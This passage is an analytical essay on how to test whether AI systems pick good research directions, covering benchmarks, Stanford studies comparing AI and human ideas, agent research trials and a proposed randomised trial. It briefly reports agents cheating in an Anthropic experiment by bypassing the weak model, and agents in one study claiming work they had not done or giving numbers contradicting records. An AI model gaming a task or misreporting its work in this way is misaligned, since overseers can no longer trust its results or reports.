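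People also chose the problem and the measure of success. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively. He regards proposing directions as the only meaningful role that people played in the experiment. This probably understates the human part, because Anthropic also detected and disqualified entries in which agents cheated. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak model.

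Models might still learn to choose problems as a by-product of learning to design experiments. A researcher behind TASTE, the test based on experts' preferences between proposals, discussed this possibility publicly. The researcher expects models' taste to improve substantially where results are easy to check, at least in the subjects covered by the training, because laboratories can train models on problems with clear scores. It is uncertain whether the improvement will extend to questions without clear scores. The researcher also suspects that training on one hard-to-check task doesn't help much with others, since models would probably be much stronger by now if it did.

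Some transfer is plausible, because noticing a confounded experiment or estimating a method's chance of working should help with any proposal. But a model that has learned only from problems with a metric has had little practice judging whether a question matters, and may come to prefer questions that are easy to score.

Scores on the two benchmarks show no clear relation so far. The table compares five models that took both tests.

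| Model | Compute multiplier on TasteVal | Agreement with experts on TASTE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 45 |

Five models are too few to rule out a relation, especially when TASTE scores are so noisy.

It would be more informative to train a model on tasks like TasteVal's and compare its judgement of proposals before and after. If the training raised the model's agreement with experts from 55 to 65 per cent, a test with about 380 pairs of proposals would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. TASTE has roughly a quarter as many pairs. Anthropic has also suggested that if agents discover weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, it could use those methods to train models on work that is harder to check, such as planning research projects.

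## Carrying out AI and human ideas and comparing the results

A more direct test is to collect project ideas from people and from an AI system, carry them out under the same conditions, and compare the finished work. The main example is two Stanford University studies on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with a newer one.

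### How the ideas looked on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 NLP researchers write one project idea each. The team limited the ideas to prompting (improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions) because such projects need little computing power. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as social bias or mathematics, and the team matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic.

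The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked them by comparing them in pairs. One of the researchers also separately picked from the agent's ideas by hand. All ideas followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

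Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10. The table shows the averages.

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas selected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counted as one observation. Their small overall lead was significant only when a person had selected the AI ideas, and then only in some analyses.

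The comparison favoured the AI system in one respect, because its ideas were the best of about 200, while 37 of the 49 researchers thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the researchers ranked their submissions in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas, so these were fairly ordinary by their standards.

The reviews were also unreliable. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other group agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility. An idea could therefore score well by sounding new, even if reviewers doubted it was feasible.

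### What happened when people carried them out

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to turn ideas from the first study into finished projects. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Twenty-four received AI ideas and 19 received human ones. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours each. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

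The next table compares the scores before and after the work. Changes may differ slightly from the rounded scores.

| Criterion | Human: before | Human: after | Change | AI: before | AI: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
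| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

After the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. The AI ideas went from scoring higher than the human ideas on every criterion to scoring lower.

It is less certain that the human ideas were really better. Their lead in excitement, effectiveness and overall score is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but each project had four or five reviews, which are not independent of one another. When each project counts once, none of the differences is significant. The published results suggest that projects' average overall scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 120 projects, or some 12,000 hours of work, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.56-point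 difference in overall score.

Part of the AI ideas' fall may also be regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores that are partly due to luck tend to be lower when measured again. The 24 AI ideas had scored 5.38 overall before execution, but the 49 in the original AI set averaged 4.83. The 19 human ideas had scored close to the average of the original human set. Given how little reviewers agreed, much of the AI ideas' initial advantage was probably luck. If both groups had started from the averages of their full sets, the AI ideas' fall beyond the human ideas' fall would shrink from 1.35 points to 0.70 overall, and from 1.83 to 1.04 for effectiveness, but would hardly change for novelty. The correction would be smaller if some of the 24 came from the hand-selected set.

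Neither group scored well in absolute terms. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means that a major AI conference would reject the paper. The two groups' scores also overlapped a lot. Of eight randomly selected projects that Si and colleagues published in full, the five based on AI ideas scored between 2.3 and 5.0, and the three based on human ideas scored between 3.0 and 5.3. With so few projects, the averages provide little evidence about which source is more likely to produce a rare outstanding idea.

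### What random assignment does and doesn't fix

Random assignment separates an idea's merit from the skill of whoever carries it out, because a skilled researcher is as likely to receive an AI idea as a human one. Any remaining differences between the two groups are due to chance. For example, researchers with AI ideas were somewhat more familiar with their topics but worked 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those with human ideas. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally and thought both had followed the original ideas about equally closely, so poor execution probably doesn't explain the fall in the AI ideas' scores.

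Dropouts could weaken this protection. Sixty-six people started and 23 didn't finish, one because the idea was too vague and the rest for personal reasons. But people may give up a dull project sooner when they get busy. If that happened more often with one kind of idea, the finished projects would no longer be a fair sample.

The rules also removed an advantage that human ideas normally have. A researcher who thinks of a project often knows more about it than the proposal includes, and can change the method when it fails. In this study, strangers carried out the human ideas, and nobody could substantially change the method. The study therefore tested the ideas as written. This suits a laboratory that assigns both AI and human proposals to its staff, but it may underestimate how well the researchers would have done with their own ideas.

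Participants could still change experimental details, and made about three changes per idea. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and the participants replaced them with automatic evaluation to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had said that using native speakers could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticized the lack of manual evaluation. Proposing an unaffordable evaluation is a real weakness, and the instructions had asked for projects that would fit into three months, so the replacement was less unfair to the AI idea than it looks. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

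The design gives results in months instead of years, but the final measure is still expert opinion. The reviewers were better informed than those who judged only the proposals, because they could see whether a method worked, while reviewers of the proposals often assumed that it would. The ideas were small projects on assigned topics, so the study provides little evidence about choosing a research direction that would take years.

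### Ranking proposals on paper

The same score meant different things for AI and human ideas, which is the most important result for anyone who ranks proposals. The AI ideas scored 0.79 points higher overall when reviewers read the proposals, but 0.56 points lower after the ideas had been carried out. A funder relying on the first reviews would have preferred the AI ideas and probably gained nothing. This is a problem for every test that compares AI and human proposals without carrying them out, including the comparison with James Snyder's papers in political science. Newer models may write proposals that are easier or harder to overrate, so researchers would have to measure the bias again for each model. A laboratory could carry out a random sample of proposals from each source to measure the bias, then adjust the ratings of the rest.

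Ratings of the written proposals were also poor at separating good from bad ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, which would mean that the more exciting proposals tended to turn out worse. But these figures are very imprecise. Combining the two groups gives a correlation for overall scores of about 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.30 to 0.33. Ratings of proposals may therefore be useless, or about as good as the weak but useful proxy with r = 0.3 in the earlier examples. Unreliable reviews at both stages would also make the measured correlations weaker than the true ones.

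### Later comparisons with newer models

In the closest 2026 comparison, by Chen and colleagues, AI agents did better than experienced researchers at reducing known faults in language models. The team implemented 30 human ideas, covering seven of the ten faults studied, and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents outscored the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

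This experiment differs from the Stanford one because the agents could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault in up to 48 hours. If they worked at a steady pace, they needed about 20 attempts to beat the best of about four human ideas. The scoring also put first attempts at a disadvantage, since a method got zero if it failed to improve any one of several benchmarks or damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero, though one round of revision might have raised some of those scores. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison.

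Automated execution would make such comparisons much cheaper, but the results may depend on which model implements the ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose 50 ways to improve a training method for mathematical reasoning. When Claude implemented these ideas itself, 84 per cent of them ran and produced a valid result, compared with only 42 per cent when GPT-5 implemented them. GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than Claude did, so it was probably worse at implementation. Counting unfinished projects as bad ideas would therefore have made the same 50 ideas look much worse when GPT-5 implemented them.

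Si and colleagues also let models revise their ideas over ten rounds of experiments and compared the best results with those of people. On the mathematics task, the best AI method reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, slightly above the 68.8 per cent of the best student in a Stanford course. The second task was to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best AI method took 19.7 minutes, compared with the human record of 2.1 minutes, which came from a public competition and is a much higher standard than a course assignment.

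### Good questions and failed projects

The Stanford studies varied the source of the idea and had people carry it out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents research questions that came from people. They took the questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to the NeurIPS conference, gave each to an agent, and asked people who had written the original papers to grade the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model's input data have changed since its training. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for computing.

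The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to their computing environment and hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had sought could not exist.

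A weak test can easily eliminate a good idea. Suppose two of six approaches would work, and a quick experiment detects a real effect only 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who drops any approach that gets one negative result would then have a 64 per cent chance of dropping both good ones.

The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

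Two questions are a weak basis for generalising, and the grading may have been biased. The graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway fashion. The team also mentions AI-written papers that passed blind review, though developers can submit many such papers and report only the successes. No human researcher had to answer either question in six days, so the study doesn't compare agents with people under equal conditions. Still, the detailed criticisms make it unlikely that bias alone explains scores this low.

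The study shows why a failed project doesn't prove that its direction was bad. The people who chose these questions had already written papers about them that Kirgis and colleagues considered high-quality, but someone who saw only the agents' papers might have concluded that the questions weren't worth studying. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found even more failures on directions that experts had chosen. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished follow-ups to their own work, and nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

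How strongly a failure counts as evidence against a direction depends on how often the same team would succeed with a good one. Suppose that 30 per cent of directions are good, that an able team succeeds with 40 per cent of good directions and 5 per cent of bad ones, and that a weak team succeeds with 10 per cent of good directions and 1 per cent of bad ones.

| Result | Chance that the direction is good |
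|---|---|
| Before any project | 30% |
| The weak team fails | 28% |
| The able team fails | 21% |
| Three able teams fail independently | 10% |
| The able team succeeds | 77% |

One failure by a weak team is almost no evidence that a research direction is bad, while one success by an able team is strong evidence that it is good. If an AI system's proposals go to weak agents and people's proposals go to strong laboratories, the AI's directions will look worse even if they are equally good.

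### Separating the idea from the execution

Some researchers try to separate the quality of the ideas from the quality of the execution after the work is finished. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones and attributed 29 per cent of the difference in quality to execution and the rest to the ideas. This fits the view that AI systems are weaker at choosing what to study than at studying it. However, an exact split can be misleading, because a good idea improves a paper more when it is carried out well.

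Suppose a paper's value is the quality of its idea multiplied by the quality of its execution. A human paper scores 0.8 for the idea and 0.9 for execution, giving 0.72, and an AI paper scores 0.5 and 0.7, giving 0.35. Replacing the AI idea with the human one raises the AI paper's value to 0.56, which closes 57 per cent of the gap. But if we replace the execution first, the value rises only to 0.45, and replacing the idea then closes the remaining 73 per cent. Both calculations are correct, so no single percentage describes how much the idea contributed.

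Having several teams carry out each idea would be more informative. In the Stanford follow-up, only one person worked on each idea, so the averages for the two groups are meaningful, but nobody can tell whether a particular project failed because of its idea. If ideas and teams contribute equally to the variation in results, one project's outcome correlates at 0.71 with the merit of its idea, and the average over three teams correlates at 0.87. AI agents could make this affordable, but a laboratory should still have people carry out some ideas, because agents may be worse at implementing proposals that rely on knowledge the author never wrote down.

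## A randomised trial of research directions

The most direct test would have an AI system and human researchers nominate whole research directions, then assign these by lottery to teams with equal budgets. Assessors who didn't know whether a direction came from the AI or from humans would compare the results over ten years. Si and colleagues randomly assigned small project ideas in this way, but their projects lasted three months and the topics were fixed.

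### How the trial would work

The organisers would start with a brief that names a field, a budget and the available equipment, such as "the biology of bacterial viruses, up to $2 million over five years". The AI system and the human experts would each nominate the same number of directions. Each side could consider any number of options but would have to choose its own final list, because if people picked the AI system's best suggestions, the trial would partly test their judgement. The human experts should be people who set research directions for others. The organisers would also have to decide whether these experts could use AI. Banning it would give a cleaner comparison, but the trial would resemble real research less and less as researchers use AI more. Adding a third group of experts with AI assistance would let the organisers compare the AI system with both assisted and unassisted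 experts, but would require 50% more directions.

Editors would rewrite all the nominations in one format and remove any that were dangerous or impossible within the budget, but they shouldn't filter for quality. A panel that rejected strange-looking proposals would remove the cases where the AI system might see something the panel had missed. If both sides nominated the same direction, the organisers could record a tie without funding it, since its outcome can't show which side chose better. Ties would reduce the overall difference between the sides. If a third of the nominations were ties and the AI system's other choices were 0.3 standard deviations better, its overall advantage would be 0.2.

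Teams would agree beforehand to work on whatever direction they drew within their specialty. They could change their methods or abandon a direction that had clearly failed, but the result would still count for the side that nominated the direction. Otherwise a side could improve its average by having its worst choices dropped. At the start, the organisers would ask each team to guess the source of its direction, which would show how well the editing had hidden the source.

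People, rather than AI systems, should judge the trial's results. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human and AI reviewers graded 32 anonymised one-page plans for eight projects, with one human and three AI plans per project. The AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human plans, while the human reviewers showed no such preference. Nobody knows which reviewers were right, but a trial can't rely on AI judges if they may favour AI plans.

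The organisers would publish the outcome measures before the lottery. They might choose the following.

| Time after the start | Measures |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Blind expert rating of the first results; whether the team would continue with its own money |
| 3 years | Independent replication; number of outside groups building on the work |
| 10 years | Blind panel rating of the direction's total contribution; use outside research |

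One of these has to be the main outcome, and the ten-year panel rating is closest to the claim being tested. Six independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, so an organiser who could choose the measure afterwards would often find something to report. Prior opinions about AI could also do the most damage when measures are chosen. Kirgis, Kapoor and their co-authors, who tested agents on unpublished research questions in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, would like future teams to include "adversarial collaborators". In a trial of directions, sceptics and enthusiasts could agree on the measures before seeing the results.

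### Precedents in science funding

Funders already use lotteries to choose between proposals. In the British Academy's scheme for small research grants, Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and a random draw decides which of those that pass are funded. About 60 per cent pass the first stage. Applications have risen from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 since the Academy introduced the draw. The scheme shows that researchers will accept a lottery for money, but the winners still work on their own proposals. Researchers would give up more by letting a lottery decide what they work on, and the teams willing to do so may not be typical.

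*Scientific Grant Funding* (2020), by Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li, recommends that funders run randomised trials of how they select and support research. An earlier study by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) suggests that the conditions of funding matter as well as the choice of projects. It compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long-term support and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH, whose grants are shorter and tied to particular projects. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. They were not chosen at random, so hidden differences in ability may explain part of the gap. But if long-term support does help risky work, a trial that cut off funding after a weak first year would favour whichever side nominated safer directions.

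The UK government supports experiments of this kind. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* sets out a plan to apply the scientific method to science policy, including "bold experiments" on the processes of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. But UKRI's *Metascience research grants*, which cover the effects of AI on science, last at most two years and provide up to £250,000 for a British project. A grant could pay for collecting nominations and perhaps the one-year results, but the research itself and the later follow-up would need other funding.

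*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a randomised experiment covering 34,340 new manuscripts in 150 fields. It tested whether sending authors AI feedback affected whether they revised their papers within a month and whether they took up AI writing tools within a year. An experiment of this size was feasible because sending feedback costs very little. A trial of research directions would be harder to run at that scale because every unit is a project lasting years.

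Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) illustrate how long such a trial could take in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* Their hypothetical trial compares a lottery with the usual committee at a British programme that funds health research, with benefit to patients as the outcome. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 264 funded studies. Allocating the grants would take about seven years, and the results would arrive around year 17. Running the trial might cost only £1 million, because the funder would have awarded the grants anyway. A trial of research directions would save money in the same way if it replaced part of an existing programme. Stafford and colleagues considered scientific breakthroughs too rare and too slow to be a practical outcome measure.

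### How many directions the trial needs

Suppose the AI system's directions are better by 0.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen AI direction would then beat a randomly chosen human one about 56 per cent of the time. If outcomes are roughly normal and independent, the number of directions needed on each side is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392.

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

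Directions are often related, however. If 20 of them rely on the same new technique, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of directions in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and each side needs about 1,140 directions.

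| True advantage (standard deviations) | Per side, independent | Per side, in clusters of 20 with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 284 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,140 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,550 |

If the panel's ratings correlate at only 0.5 with true value, an advantage of 0.2 appears as 0.1 in the ratings, so the next row down in the table applies.

A trial with 1,140 directions on each side would cost about $4.6 billion, at $2 million per direction. No AI laboratory runs that many separate multi-year projects. The NIH could run the trial, since 2,280 directions is about half the number of grants a year in Li and Agha's sample.

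Matching could reduce the number of directions the trial needs. If the organisers paired AI and human directions so that outcomes within a pair correlated at 0.5, they would need only 196 independent pairs. The easiest way to get such a correlation is to match by topic, but that would remove much of the difference in problem selection that the trial is supposed to measure. Matching by field, cost and type of equipment would preserve more of that difference, though it would probably reduce the number of directions by less.

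A trial needs more directions when large successes are rare. In the earlier example, one human direction in fifty was far more valuable than the rest, and the better chooser found such directions twice as often. A trial comparing these success rates, 2 and 4 per cent, would need about 1,140 directions on each side if they were all independent, and about 3,300 with the same clustering. If valuable directions were ten times rarer, it would need nearly 12,000 independent directions on each side.

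A trial of a few hundred directions could therefore detect a general improvement in quality, but not a better ability to pick breakthroughs. The panel could make the averages more stable by rating contributions on a compressed scale, such as the logarithm of value. But like dropping the outliers, this would favour safe choices, so the trial should also report the untransformed totals, however uncertain they are.

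AI agents could carry out many more directions than human teams for the same money. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes an early system in which groups of agents filed about 150 proposals, a panel scored them and a few tens became projects, with no human involvement between the call for proposals and the first project reports. It had no human comparison group, and the resulting papers have not had external review. Several groups that had never exchanged a message tested the same claim and did not all reach the same answer. A trial that relied on agents would therefore need several independent attempts at each direction, which would use up some of the savings.

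### Crowding among AI agents

The multiplier of 2.9 is only an illustration, but there is good reason to expect clustering on the AI side, because copies of one model have the same training and so tend to choose the same ideas. In *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026), Averroes Labs reports that it let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices were as clustered as if they had been spread evenly over about 60 projects. If this means that two agents had a one-in-sixty chance of picking the same project, about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs would have matched.

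Adding more agents or teams can't solve the problem. Suppose, as in the earlier example of repeated execution, that half the variation in results comes from the idea and half from the team. The outcomes of two teams working on the same project would then correlate at 0.5, and 60 distinct projects could never provide more information than 120 independent directions, no matter how many teams worked on them.

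*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports a small example of crowding. Two agents were improving a program that reads XML files. Both added a check for duplicate attribute names, submitting nearly identical versions two minutes apart with the same score. They soon duplicated another feature, even though they shared notes. These were small programming steps rather than research directions, but in both cases the second version did not raise the best score.

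Using several models makes AI-generated ideas only a little more varied. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas with five models and five agent systems. They represented the meaning of each idea mathematically and measured breadth as the average distance between ideas. The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers in the same areas. It was 0.570 between ideas from different models, which closes about a third of the gap.

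That evidence has some weaknesses. Each run started from five related papers, which would narrow anyone's ideas, and texts by language models may look alike because of their style. Most of the models were also fairly small, although the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest ideas. Textual distance also doesn't measure how strongly the outcomes would correlate, so the trial would have to estimate that from its own early results.

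The organisers could reduce crowding by not letting nominating agents see one another's choices. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) found that agents shown what others had selected chose fewer papers and concentrated on them more heavily. Isolation alone isn't enough, because isolated copies of a model can still nominate the same direction.

Fantl recommends a weighted lottery. The agent divides its field into five to ten options, weights each by how much promising work it contains, and draws one with a random number generator. It then divides that option in the same way, and continues until it reaches a single project. The 120 agents' choices were as spread out as an even split over about 890 projects. Listing options and then picking the favourite did not clearly help, so the random draw seems to have made the difference. The draw will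 sometimes select a project that the agent considers worse than its first choice, and Averroes Labs could not measure how much value that loses. In a trial, the method would also test the quality of the AI system's weights rather than its favourite directions. That may be the more useful comparison for a laboratory that plans to run hundreds of agents at once.

Crowding affects the value of the directions as well as the statistics. Suppose an AI system and human researchers each nominate 20 directions. The AI system's directions succeed 20 per cent of the time and the human ones 15 per cent, but the AI system's list contains only ten distinct projects, while the human list has no duplicates. The AI system does better if the trial scores each direction separately. But if duplicates succeed or fail together and add nothing, its list yields an average of two distinct successes and the human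 list yields three. The trial should therefore also compare whole portfolios, counting each discovery once.

A similar problem can arise even when every direction is distinct. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that AI theories clustered around a core and lacked the outliers seen among human theories. Combining many people's theories improved them more than combining the same number of AI theories. In some cases, this gave the human group the advantage even though individual AIs did slightly better than individual people. If the most valuable directions tend to be outliers, people could still make the best discoveries even when the average AI direction is better than the average human one.

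Good advice can make a group worse off if everyone follows it. New Things Under the Sun's *Prediction Technologies and Innovation* describes an experiment by Hoelzemann and co-authors in which participants chose among five options with unknown payouts. After the first round, everyone could see what the others had found and choose again. Participants who had no information about the payouts tended to spread out, which helped them find the best option. When participants were told about one option with a middling payout, many chose it, and the group was less likely to find the best one. An AI system that reliably identified fairly good directions might have the same effect on a field.

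### Estimating ten-year results early

Some answers may not require a ten-year wait. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into a prediction of a long-term outcome. It needs data from the trial, which has the short-term measures but not yet the long-term outcome, and from older projects for which both are known.

Let S be the short-term measures, X the characteristics of a direction before the trial (such as its field and cost), and Y its value after ten years. The index is the average ten-year value of older projects with the same S and X:

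h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

With random assignment, the estimated effect of AI selection is the average of h for AI directions minus its average for human ones. In the simplest case, where h is a weighted sum of the short-term measures, this becomes

effect = γ₁ΔS₁ + γ₂ΔS₂ + …,

where ΔS₁ is the AI side's lead on the first measure and γ₁ is the weight of that measure in predicting value among older projects. Suppose the AI directions lead by 0.3 standard deviations on early citations, 0.1 on use by other groups and 0.2 on expert ratings of the first results. If the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated ten-year advantage is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.11.

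The 2025 version of *The Surrogate Index* tests the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Data from only the first six quarters, combined with records from three other places, gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Averaging the effect over those six quarters would have overstated it at 11.7 points, because the benefit faded. Data from the first quarter alone gave an estimate of only 1.1 points, so very early measures can mislead badly. The index also reduced the standard error by about 35 per cent. A similar reduction in a trial of research directions would cut the number needed per side from 1,140 to about 480.

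The method relies on two main assumptions. Surrogacy means that knowing who chose a direction doesn't help predict its eventual value once we know its short-term measures and starting characteristics. Comparability means that the relation between those measures and eventual value is the same in the trial as in the older projects.

An AI system that optimises the short-term measures could violate the surrogacy assumption. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. A misleading advertisement can attract as many clicks without creating any interest in the product. Similarly, a system trained to predict early citations might choose fashionable topics that attract attention but produce no lasting results. If its entire lead on early citations came from such topics, its advantage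 in the numerical example would be 0.05 instead of 0.11.

New and older projects might not be comparable even if the AI system did not optimise for any metric. Nearly all the older projects come from a time when people chose the directions and wrote the papers. If AI agents now write many of the papers that cite new work, 50 citations may no longer indicate the same value.

More measures make the index harder to exploit, because a direction that attracts citations may still fail to replicate or to be useful to other groups, but the remaining error can be large. Suppose that AI directions could be up to 0.2 standard deviations better or worse than human ones with the same short-term measures, and that those measures reveal little about whether an AI or a human chose a direction. The true advantage in the example could then be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.31. Athey and colleagues show that if no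 such limit is assumed and a direction's value is unbounded, the effect could be any size when surrogacy fails. This is a problem for research, where a single direction can be worth more than all the others combined.

At year three, the organisers could check surrogacy by testing whether AI and human directions with the same one-year measures had done equally well. If the AI directions had done worse, the one-year index would be overrating them. Equal results would be encouraging, but a difference could still appear between years three and ten.

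### Forecasts as a cheaper complement

Forecasts can provide evidence without any new projects. Before an existing programme starts, AI systems and experts would state probabilities for definite events, such as "an independent group will replicate the main result within three years". Organisers can score them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If an AI system gives a probability of 30 per cent, an expert gives 60 per cent and the event doesn't happen, the AI system scores 0.09 and the expert scores 0.36.

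Because both sides forecast the same projects, differences between teams matter less than in the trial. If the AI system's average score is 0.02 better than the experts', and the difference on a single project has a standard deviation of 0.15, about 440 projects would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the AI system's advantage. The scores also need a simple baseline for comparison. If 30 per cent of results replicate, someone who forecasts 30 per cent every time will score 0.21 without knowing anything about the projects.

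A good forecaster isn't necessarily good at choosing problems. Many results that would replicate aren't worth having, so some of the questions should be about importance, such as whether groups in other fields will use the work. Forecasts about existing programmes also cover only directions that people proposed and funded.

Forecasts would be more informative inside the trial. Every nominator could forecast the outcomes of all the directions, including the other side's. An AI system might be poor at generating directions but good at predicting which human ones would succeed, in which case a laboratory should use it to rank proposals.

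### When the model is out of date

Any model in the trial will be obsolete long before the ten-year results arrive. This is a serious objection to using the trial to decide whether to trust a particular model, and more funding would not remove it.

One way to keep the result useful after a newer model appears is to save an exact copy of the tested model and the instructions it received. The tested model only has to nominate directions once, so the trial doesn't depend on keeping it running. A later laboratory could give the old and new models the same new briefs and compare their choices. If they chose much the same directions, the old result would probably still be useful. If their choices were very different, the old result would be weak evidence about the new model, and a higher score on other benchmarks wouldn't guarantee that the new model's choices were better.

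The organisers could instead test a selection method across model versions. They would use the latest model each year but keep the same brief, search procedure and rules for choosing a final list. Ten yearly rounds of 114 directions per side would reach the total of 1,140. The pooled result would show whether the method had chosen better than people on average over the decade. The individual rounds would be too small to rank the versions. With the same clustering, each would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.63 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

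New models could also join a trial that is already under way. A model released in year two could forecast the three-year outcomes of every direction, using only the original nominations, and be scored a year later. Its training data may include early results, so the organisers would have to keep those results private or give them to all the forecasters.

A ten-year trial would show which early measures predicted the value of AI-chosen directions. Even after the trial's models were obsolete, researchers could use those results to build a better surrogate index and test newer models in a year or two, provided that nobody had trained the newer models to improve the measures in the index.
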